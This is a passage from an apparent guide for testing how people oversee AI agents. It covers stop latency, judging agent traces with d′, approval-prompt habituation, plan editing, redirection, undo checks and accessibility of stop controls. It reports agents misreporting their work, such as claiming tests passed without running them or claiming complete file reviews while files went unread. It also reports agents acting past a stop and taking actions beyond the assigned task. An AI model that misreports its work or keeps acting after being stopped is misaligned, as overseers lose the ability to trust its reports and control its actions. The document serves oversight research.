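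How long an agent takes to stop also depends on when the command arrives. If the agent always finishes its current step, a stop sent at a random moment waits, on average, for half of the step it lands in, and it is more likely to land in a long step than a short one. Suppose an agent takes nine steps of 2 seconds and one of 60 seconds. The long step takes up 77% of the run, so the average wait is about 23 seconds and the longest is 60. Halving the average step length of 7.8 seconds would give an estimate of only about 4 seconds. The tester should therefore include stops just after the longest step has begun, and report the longest latency as well as the average.

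The tester should keep logging for several minutes after the screen shows "Stopped", and longer if the agent can schedule work. The tester then sends a harmless message, such as a question about the time, to see whether the old task starts again as it did in the Codex case. If the agent is still acting when the observation period ends, the trial counts as a failed stop. Leaving that trial out of the average would make the product look better than it is.

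If users can stop the agent by typing, the tester also needs the words people would use. People who haven't read the help page can write down what they would type if the agent were deleting their email. The tester sends each phrase during a run, including those with capitals, typing errors or other languages, and reports the share that end the run. For Yue's three messages, that share would have been zero. The same test should include some ordinary messages containing the word "stop", to check that they don't end the run by accident.

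### Comparing the log, the screen and the user's account

Suppose the shop owner whose agent is emailing last year's prices presses Stop after three emails have gone out. The screen shows "Stopped" 0.4 seconds later, but a fourth email leaves at 1.5 seconds and a helper agent sends two more, the last at 9 seconds. The stop latency is 9 seconds, though a team that measured only how quickly the button responded would record 0.4 seconds. The screen wrongly showed "Stopped" for the 8.6 seconds in between.

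In a session with participants, the tester asks three questions soon after the stop, before anyone has checked the mailbox:

- What did the agent do before it stopped?
- What did it cancel?
- Is anything still running?

The tester compares each answer with the log at the moment the participant gave it. Suppose an owner says, half a minute after pressing Stop, that three emails went out and that nothing is running, but is wrong about the number of emails. A single question about whether the agent had stopped would have missed the mistake, and the owner would not know that three customers had the wrong prices. Wrong answers to the third question matter most when the agent is still working, because a participant who believes it has finished has no reason to try to stop it again.

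Participants then get a minute to look through the interface and answer again. If their answers improve, the information was there but they hadn't seen it, and the team can move it next to the word "Stopped". If they still give the wrong number, the tester checks whether the interface contains the right one. Yan recommends that agents confirm a stop with a lasting change of state and distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones. The shop owner could then see a list of the six customers who received the old prices and a count of the 34 emails the agent never sent.

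## Reading the agent's record and judging its result

A family with two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. They ask an agent how much they would save with annual passes instead of daily tickets. The agent visits some websites, does the arithmetic and reports a figure. Before relying on it, the family needs to know what the agent did, found, assumed and left undone, and whether the figure is right.

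This task comes from the first of three studies of how people check an agent's work in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). A tester could ask one question about each thing the family needs to know. The answers below describe an invented run based on problems found in that study.

| What the reader needs to know | Question | Correct answer for this run |
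|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Where did it get the ticket prices? | From another company's website, not the aquarium's |
| What it found | Which ticket prices did it find? | The adult price for one particular Tuesday |
| What it assumed | What kind of visitor did it have in mind? | Someone who lives outside Washington State |
| What it left undone | Which price did it fail to find? | The older child's, which it estimated |
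| Whether the result is right | Is the saving correct? | No, because the estimate was too low |

The questions about what the agent did, found, assumed and left undone test comprehension, and the tester can take the correct answers from the agent's log. The question about the saving tests judgement. Open questions work best, because a participant who is asked "Did the agent estimate the child's price?" learns where to look.

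The tester also has to decide before the sessions what counts as a correct result. The aquarium's prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed disagreed on whether to use the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices.

Comprehension questions can show whether a new layout helps people find information. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent runs, viewing one run in the agent's standard dashboard and the other in a new interface. With the new interface, the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds and the share of correct answers rose from 80% to 93%, although a single score of 50% with the dashboard explains part of the rise. The quiz included guidance on where to find the information, so the study measured how well people could look things up, not whether they could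 judge the agent's work.

### What the final report leaves out

Many participants in the aquarium study checked the final answer rather than the trace, but a final report usually covers only a small part of the run. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' reports with their logs in a collection of 5,851 sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. On average, reports referred to about one action in eleven.

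Readers don't want an agent to list 59 actions in its report, but the few claims it makes need supporting evidence. For example, one agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files and not run them.

Agents' reports can also conceal unfinished work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 409 of those runs it claimed a complete review, and in another 213 it didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file.

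If an agent's report omits unfinished work, a participant who answers that the agent left nothing undone has understood the report correctly. When an answer matches the report but not the log, the team has to correct the report's content, because making it easier to read won't help.

### The cost of more detail

The full trace of an agent's run contains more information than the agent's reports, but it takes longer to read. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much information each kind of record contains by having language models answer 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks. The models scored 52.0% when they read only the agent's reports, 73.6% with everything displayed in the terminal, and 92.7% with the full trace. The terminal text was about four times as long as the reports.

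These scores measure what a reader could learn from each record, which may be more than people actually learn. A person may skim the terminal text or give up, and listening to it through a screen reader can take longer than reading it.

Better writing can recover some of the missing information. When a model with access to the complete record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores on a subset of the questions rose from 67.2% to 75.5%. Human annotators found that more than half of the missing information concerned things the report had mentioned but not explained. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program but didn't identify the two scripts the agent had written for it or explain what each did.

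In the aquarium task, the summary "Compared four visits with annual passes" omits that the agent guessed the price of a child's ticket. A forty-step trace may include the guess, but only on one line. Adding "Child's ticket price not found; estimated" would lengthen the summary by only a few words, and the family would know what to check.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested a similar trade-off with people checking AI answers against a document. People checked answers faster with retrieved passages or a model's explanation than with the full document, and were no less accurate overall. But for answers that combined information into lists or summaries, they were slightly less accurate with either aid, and they accepted more of these answers when they saw an explanation.

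### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and d′

To measure judgement, the tester gives participants a mix of correct and faulty results, using seeded errors or recorded failures, and asks them to accept or reject each one. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty results they reject. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct results they reject. The measure d′ ("d-prime") combines the two:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

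The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve that has that proportion of the curve's area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0.

Suppose a participant rejects 14 of 20 faulty results and 4 of 20 correct ones. H is 0.70 and F is 0.20, so d′ = 0.524 − (−0.842), or about 1.37. Someone who rejects faulty and correct results equally often has a d′ of 0 and can't tell them apart.

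A more suspicious participant might reject 18 of the 20 faulty results but also 9 of the 20 correct ones. Their d′ is about 1.41, almost the same. An interface that only made people more suspicious would raise the hit rate but barely change d′, because they would be no better at telling faulty results from correct ones.

The formula assumes that people's impressions of correct and faulty results follow normal curves with the same spread. It also gives no finite value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of rejections and 1 to each total.

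Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, can mislead when most results are correct. The participant who rejects 14 faulty results and 4 correct ones judges 30 of the 40 correctly, or 75%. If the agent gets only 5 results in 100 wrong at home, this person would judge 79.5% correctly with the same hit and false-alarm rates. Someone who accepted every result without looking would score 95% and catch no errors.

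The tester should also record how long each judgement takes, how confident the participant is, and where they think the error lies. A participant might reject the aquarium figure because they dislike the website, without noticing that the price was a guess, and their verdict would still count as a hit.

### Three studies of an agent's trace

The studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Washington, had 12 participants each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some knowledge of agents. The studies used Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising an agent that operates a web browser. Its standard trace lists the plan, every action and summaries of groups of actions, next to screenshots of the browser.

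In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could change the plan, take over the browser or try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors, the results were:

| Task | Attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Compare aquarium passes with daily tickets | 12 | 10 |

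In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the correct answer. In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The trace recorded all three items in the cart when there were only two, and the participant believed it. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. One said that after missing something, "it's hard for me to go back".

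The second study tried three shorter designs, with the full trace still available:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as a sequence of linked boxes.
- The citation design explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened the supporting screenshots.
- The specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

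The researchers prepared these summaries by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the specification showed a tick for it. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged two faulty results and one correct result with each design.

| Design | Right about faulty results | Right about correct results | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
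| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Participants did best with the specification but took more than two minutes longer with it than with the other designs. Each design had its own tasks, so some of the difference may come from task difficulty. Each design also had only 12 judgements of a correct result, so a single participant could change that percentage by eight points. Participants could answer that they had too little information, and the researchers realised only during the study that this was sometimes a valid answer.

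For the third study, the researchers combined the specification and the full trace in a new interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Links led to the relevant line of the trace, a highlighted screenshot and the website. Twelve new participants judged four results with the standard trace and four with the new interface, with a soft limit of five minutes per result. Half of the results were faulty.

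| Measure | Standard trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all results | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time to reject a faulty result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when accepting a faulty result | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which puts seconds and confidence ratings on the same scale. For the time to reject a faulty result, the difference is −41.2 seconds and the combined standard deviation is about 61.7, so the ratio is −0.67. Small samples tend to exaggerate this ratio, so the formula multiplies it by a correction slightly below 1, here about 0.97, which gives −0.65. The researchers treated 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

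The study had only 12 participants, so its confidence intervals are wide. The new interface may have saved a great deal of time or none. The interval for accuracy runs from a moderate loss to a large gain, so the study didn't show that the interface has no effect on accuracy. The interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero. Some of these figures also include several judgements by the same person, which give less information than the same number of judgements by different people.

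The small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct results. The published averages imply that participants rejected two correct results with the standard trace and none with the new interface, while rejecting 13 of 24 faulty results with each. With the half-case correction, those two judgements raise d′ from 1.38 to 2.15. A tester with a small sample should therefore publish the counts of hits and false alarms alongside d′.

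With the new interface, people who accepted a faulty result were more confident on average (4.82) than people who rejected one (4.23). The researchers suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to this, since some of them marked requirements the agent had not met.

### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the second study, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". Accepting an agent's output or action when it is wrong is called overreliance. The flowchart, which drew the most attention to the process, had the lowest score on faulty results.

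A sensible process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because the same process can also lead to a wrong answer. "Find the ticket prices, find the pass prices, compare them" describes both a correct aquarium run and one in which the agent guessed a price. The error is in how the agent carried out one step, and a summary tends to leave that out. But participants also struggled when a design separated the evidence from the process, so removing the process altogether isn't a good solution.

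An agent's report can also make the process look more orderly than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than what the agent had done. A user who approved the plan may then see no reason to check the log, because the report matches what they expected.

Agreement with the answer can have a similar effect. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, even when they had missed flaws in its reasoning. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right.

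*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared different kinds of explanation by asking high school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems, which most of them couldn't solve themselves. Each participant saw four correct and four wrong answers, and each kind of explanation had 25 participants. The rates and d′ values below were calculated from the published acceptance rates.

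| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of that trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. But the reasoning trace did about as well on d′, which measures this ability, and people were 60.4% accurate with either. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted more of the correct answers but caught no more of the wrong ones, whereas people who saw the arguments for and against caught more of the wrong ones. The arguments would therefore be the better choice where a missed error would have serious consequences,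 though people who saw them still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

Participants rated the one-sided argument helpful in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation, yet people who saw it rejected the fewest wrong answers. The study used exam problems rather than agent runs, so it doesn't show how well people would judge an answer if they could check it, for example by looking up a price on a website.

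### Better checks and better tools

People who miss an error have often tried to check the work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants went beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 programming tasks with a hidden fault. But in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 tasks, their checks produced evidence of the fault, though in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

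One hidden fault made a billing program ignore refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the fault, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. A tester who records which checks people make can tell whether they need help choosing a check or understanding its result.

Feedback may help with both. Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first half of the study and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. They made extra checks about as often as before, but recognised the fault much more often. They may have learned to check better, or the feedback may have alerted them that the study contained hidden faults, as one participant suspected.

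The largest reported gain came from a tool that lets people ask questions about the record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of research agents that saves every action. A separate audit agent can trace a claim to the analysis behind it, repeat the analysis, or explain why the research agents did it. Scientists working with the audit agent found 14 times as many real errors as scientists who reviewed the work manually.

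That ratio doesn't show how many errors either group missed. The audit agent also found planted errors by itself with an F1 score of 96.5%, where 100% would mean it found every error and raised no false alarms. The scientists may therefore have been passing on its findings rather than judging the research better themselves. A tester could check this by including some errors that the audit agent misses and comparing how many of them people catch with and without the tool.

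## Approving, redirecting and undoing the agent's work

A family that discovers its agent guessed the price of a child's ticket still needs the correct price, and its money back if the agent has already bought the passes. Users can change an agent's work by editing its plan before the run, answering an approval prompt, redirecting the agent or taking over midway, or undoing its actions afterwards. Each requires the user to understand something different, so each needs its own test.

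| Way of making a change | What the user must understand | Test task | Success measure | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the plan | What each step will make the agent do | Review several plans, some with a seeded fault | Faulty plans repaired, and correct plans left correct | Accepting a plausible plan, or damaging a good one |
| Answering an approval prompt | What the action will change, and whether it fits the instructions | Work through a long session that includes a few requests to refuse | Refusals of those requests, and approvals of legitimate ones | Approving out of habit |
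| Redirecting or taking over | Who is in control, and what happens to the work so far | Correct a wrong choice halfway through, then let the agent continue | A correct result that keeps the good work | Ending the task or finishing it by hand |
| Undoing | Which effects are reversible, and what else will change | Repair a mailbox after a run with seeded mistakes | A mailbox that matches the intended state | Believing a message that says "Undone" |

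According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), developers oversee coding agents by setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its output afterwards.

### Editing the plan

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes the interface from the aquarium study. Users can edit the agent's plan directly or by typing a message before they press "Accept Plan". The designers hoped that planning together would clear up ambiguous requests and let people monitor the agent less closely afterwards, but monitoring less is safe only if people catch the faults in the plan.

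In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested whether they do. Their 248 online participants used a simulated assistant, based on GPT-3.5, for six everyday tasks such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill. The assistant wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action. About half of the participants could edit the plan. Independently, about half could approve, correct or replace each action during the run, which made four groups.

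Participants in the study by He and colleagues said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Their trust counted as well placed if they trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a faulty one. On average, trust was well placed for 50% or 51% of plans in all four groups, so editing made no difference. Three of the six original plans were faulty, so someone who trusted every original plan would also have scored 50%. Among people who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each faulty plan.

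Editing improved the results of one faulty plan but worsened those of some good ones. In a currency task, the plan put two transactions into a single step, so the assistant always missed one of them. Editing raised the share of correct results from zero to 10–13%. A tutorial had explained that each step could produce only one action, but the plan made sense as ordinary English and most people left the fault in. The plan for setting an alarm was already correct, and editing lowered the share of correct results from 89–95% to 75–82%. Involvement in planning also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

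A correct plan doesn't guarantee a correct run. In a task about a trip to Japan, the assistant often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, even though the plan was right. Only 3% to 6% of results were correct when participants couldn't change the assistant's actions, compared with 22% to 23% when they could. These success rates are out of date because current models write better plans than GPT-3.5 did. There is less reason to think people have become better at spotting faults in plausible plans.

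Later studies also found that involvement can raise trust, but they did not show that the trust was deserved. In *Waypoint* (2026), 15 of 16 participants said that a more detailed plan review helped them understand better what a coding agent would do. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan alone (an average rating of 3.88, compared with 3.38 for the alternative), which is useful only if the plans they approve are sound. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), people's trust in a language model rose from 3.62 before the task to 5.54 during it, on a 7-point scale, while their checks became lighter later in the session.

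A plan-editing test should therefore include both correct and faulty plans, and score them separately. If participants repair five plans and damage five others, the average quality may not change, and the team would not learn that it has two problems to fix.

### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

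A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most requests may deserve approval. Suppose a user should refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. A perfectly careful user approves the other 970, or 97%. Someone who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but on average catches only about one of the 30 that should be refused.

The rate also excludes prompts that people no longer see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep work going rather than growing trust. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) adds that often the only alternative to constant prompts is an automated reviewer that users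 have little or no control over.

### Testing whether people read the prompts

A study of whether people read approval prompts has to include some that they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

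The decline fits habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps recurring. But people who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start. The testers also weren't risking their own work. Anthropic used the result to support replacing most prompts with its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so d′ can't be calculated.

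Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, counted refusals of both unsafe and legitimate requests. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and, several steps later, asks to send the auditor that file. An approval prompt that shows only the next action gives the user no reason to refuse, because the recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable.

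Eighty volunteers each used one of four kinds of prompt to answer 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The d′ values in the last column are calculated from the published counts, treating refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a legitimate one as a false alarm.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 1.26 |
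| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 1.45 |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 1.60 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 1.77 |

Fuller prompts made people better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, not just more suspicious. Most of the improvement came from showing the facts at all. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as task type, the consequence statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They might do worse in ordinary use, where unsafe requests are rare and people answer far more than 12 prompts.

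Some prompts show nothing about what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, 31 of which involved uninformative prompts. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

It can also be hard to say which requests people should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40% of these seven and let the agent complete 94% of the actions that the task required. They approved 88% of requests to call the airport and confirm a flight, but only 21% of requests to post publicly that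 the user was travelling. Some may have approved the call because they wanted the agent to make it.

A second group in Yan's study first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved 67% of the excessive requests that reached them. Participants who chose "never" didn't see those requests, so those who saw them were probably more willing to approve them. Even so, the rules blocked only 40% of the excessive actions overall, compared with 60% when people decided on each action separately.

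The tester should plant requests that break an explicit instruction, such as "don't delete anything from my accountant". Most of the other requests should be legitimate, and every session should be long enough for habits to form. The tester should also randomize when the first planted request appears, for example after five requests for some participants and after eighty for others. If refusals then fall as the number of earlier requests rises, the tester can attribute the decline to those requests rather than to the kind of person who answers them quickly. "Always allow" clicks should be counted too, because a single one may keep a planted request from appearing.

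### How often an agent should ask

Each extra check interrupts the user, but a long gap between checks lets an error spread through later steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this trade-off as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use three agents, and seven of them disliked being able to check only at the end. Participants typically checked whether the result was right, looked through the steps from the beginning to find the problem, told the agent how to correct it, and waited for the agent to redo the work.

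Suppose the user has verified the work up to step i, and the next check comes at step j. The model gives the expected time for the rest of the task as:

T(i, j) = C + P₀ × V(j) + Σ Pₘ × [Dₘ + Kₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)]

C is the time needed to confirm the result at step j. P₀ is the probability that every step since the last check is right, which is the product of those steps' success rates. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j, and Pₘ is the probability that the first error occurs at step m. If it does, the user inspects the steps up to m (Dₘ) and explains the correction (Kₘ). The agent then redoes steps m to j (Rₘ), and the schedule continues from m − 1, the last step known to be right. A program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that minimise the total.

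One of the researchers' simulations has 16 image-editing steps, each with a 91% chance of being right, so the agent completes only about 22% of runs without an error. Inspecting a step takes 3 seconds and redoing one takes 10. If the user finds an error in step 2 only at the end, diagnosis takes 6 seconds and redoing 15 steps takes 150. If the user also checks the work after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, and diagnosis and redoing take 36 seconds instead of 156. The extra check adds 10 seconds.

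The recommended timing of checks depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. Under the model, users should check almost every step of this task when each step has a success rate of 70% or less. The recommended number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end is best. Checks should be closer together around error-prone steps, and further apart when confirming takes longer or when diagnosing errors and redoing steps are quick.

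Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people and a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Participants did each kind of task once with checks at the recommended points and once with a check only at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 participants preferred them. The checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early in the task and by 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

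Both runs in every comparison contained an error. In a run without one, extra checks only add time, so the average saving in ordinary use would be smaller. The model also assumes that people recognise an error whenever they check, but participants in the preliminary study failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. The model does not account for habituation either. If people refuse fewer dangerous requests after 50 prompts, as in Anthropic's experiment, adding checks early in a task could make later checks less effective.

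The model includes only time, so permanently deleting a file would count the same as putting the wrong item in a shopping basket if both took equally long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. Their suggestion fits the findings of *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), in which 20 students tried OpenClaw on five tasks. The students' wish to approve the agent's actions was strongest for email, which the study links to discomfort with irreversible actions.

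### Redirecting and taking over

Some problems become visible only once the agent is working. Huq and colleagues examined why people intervened when 20 participants each used an agent for ten set web tasks and ten of their own choosing. Participants corrected errors, such as a location filter the agent selected before it had finished a product search, and stopped the agent when it kept repeating useless actions. They also handled steps the agent struggled with, such as drop-down menus and tests meant to block bots, and sometimes took over early to prevent a mistake.

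Users also intervened when the agent ignored their preferences or when they had never stated them. Someone who asked for toothpaste, for example, might not mention a brand until the agent started choosing the wrong one. A test that contains only clear errors would miss this reason for redirecting an agent.

The four groups of participants that the researchers identified handled these moments differently.

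| Pattern | When people stepped in | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Rarely, and usually late | They tended to keep control, often to finish the task themselves |
| Hands-on | Often, and relatively late | They alternated with the agent |
| Hands-off | Rarely | The agent completed most tasks from start to finish |
| Collaborative | Selectively, and earlier | They consistently handed control back |

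The researchers fixed the number of groups at four, which leaves an average of five people in each, so another sample might divide differently. The patterns are still a good reason to record what happens after an intervention, because a user who corrects one step and a user who gives up on the agent may press the same button.

An agent could decide when to ask people for input by predicting when they would intervene. In the test data, people intervened at about one step in seven, so a program that never predicts an intervention is right at 85.3% of steps. The best trained model had the same accuracy, but its F1 score for interventions was 0.302, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.257 for predicting an intervention at every step. Huq and colleagues report accuracy improvements of 61.4% to 63.4% over untrained models, which were right at only 18% to 24% of steps.

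Users nevertheless rated an agent with these predictions 36.8% higher on average than an earlier version. Only 4 of the 16 people who rated it had used both versions, so the comparison is weak. The commercial models in the prediction test, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, are also several generations old.

When people can't easily redirect an agent, they may end the task instead. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected. This protected them from some manipulation, even when they hadn't recognised it, but left the task unfinished. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missing rapid changes. Participants were also frustrated when the agent chose between several valid options without asking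 them. Some agents designed for blind users try to solve this problem by pausing to let the user choose.

To test redirection, the tester needs a task in which the agent makes a mistake partway through otherwise useful work. For example, the inbox agent might correctly archive 200 newsletters and then start archiving a shop's invoices. The participant succeeds if the invoices end up in the inbox, the 200 newsletters stay archived, and the agent archives the remaining newsletters without repeating the mistake. A log of who performed each action shows whether the participant redirected the agent or finished the task by hand.

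In a takeover test, the tester also asks participants who is in control and what will happen next, since even the words "Take Over" misled a participant in the Carnegie Mellon study. Participants should change something during the takeover, such as moving a message to another folder, and then hand control back to the agent. If the agent moves the message back, it has resumed with outdated information about the mailbox.

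### Checking that undo restores the work

The tester begins an undo test by saving a copy of the mailbox and writing down what it should contain after the repair, which will differ from the copy because the user wants to keep the agent's correct changes. Suppose the agent correctly archives 400 newsletters but also archives 12 invoices, removes their "Accounts" label and creates a filter that will archive the shop's future mail. The participant clicks Undo, and the screen shows "12 messages restored".

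That message may be true even if the repair is incomplete. The invoices could be back in the inbox without their labels, and the filter could still be active. The tester compares the messages, folders, labels and settings with the written list, then sends another invoice from the shop. If it goes straight to the archive, the undo has failed, and the participant might not discover this for a month.

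The tester reports what share of the wrong changes the participant reversed and what share of the correct changes survived. The test should also have the participant do some work after the agent's run, such as starring a message, because an undo that returns the whole mailbox to its earlier state would erase that work. The participant then says what they think is still wrong, and the tester compares the answer with the mailbox.

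Some effects are beyond the reach of any undo control:

| What the agent did | What the user can still do | What the user can't reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Sent an email that someone has read | Send a correction | The recipient has seen the contents |
| Published a private detail | Delete the post | People may have read or copied it |
| Exposed a password or access token | Cancel it and create a new one | Someone may already have used it |
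| Permanently deleted the only copy of a file | Recreate what they remember | The original is gone |

Some of these effects matter more than others. When Anthropic graded harmful actions by coding agents, it gave 0 to a fully reversible local change, such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 to irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. A tester can use a similar scale so that ten easy repairs don't outweigh one serious failure.

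Designers can also make more actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* recommends that agents prefer drafts, trial runs, recycle bins and work done in stages. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action. To test such a prompt, the tester can show participants several requests and ask which effects they could still reverse the next day. The tester can then try to reverse each effect in the test account.

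## Checking an agent interface against accessibility standards

To stop an agent, answer its prompts or undo its work, users must be able to reach the controls with the equipment they use. The main standard for checking this on a web page is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG). W3C published version 2.2 in October 2023, adding nine requirements and removing one, according to its *What's New in WCAG 2.2*. W3C reissued version 2.2 in December 2024, and it is also an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — W3C Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2025). W3C has been drafting a successor, WCAG 3.

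WCAG is a set of numbered success criteria, and an auditor judges whether a page meets each one. W3C explains each criterion on its own "Understanding SC" page. Level A criteria are the most basic, and audits usually cover levels A and AA. No criterion in WCAG 2.2 requires that a user be able to stop an agent, so an auditor must apply rules about pages to software that keeps acting after the user leaves the page.

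### Reaching and operating the stop control

**Keyboard (2.1.1, level A).** W3C's *Understanding SC 2.1.1 Keyboard (Level A)* requires that "All functionality of the content is operable through a keyboard interface". People who use speech input or switches also rely on this, because their software often sends key presses to the page. A takeover button that appears only when a mouse hovers over it would fail, unless people could also take over using the keyboard.

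The criterion allows a button to work only with a mouse, as long as some key does the same job. In W3C's example, a search form passes even though its Submit button needs a mouse, because pressing Enter in the text field also submits the search. An agent interface with a mouse-only Stop button could therefore pass if the Escape key also stops the agent, even if nothing on the screen mentions Escape. W3C advises designers to consider how people will discover such keys, but doesn't make this a condition of passing.

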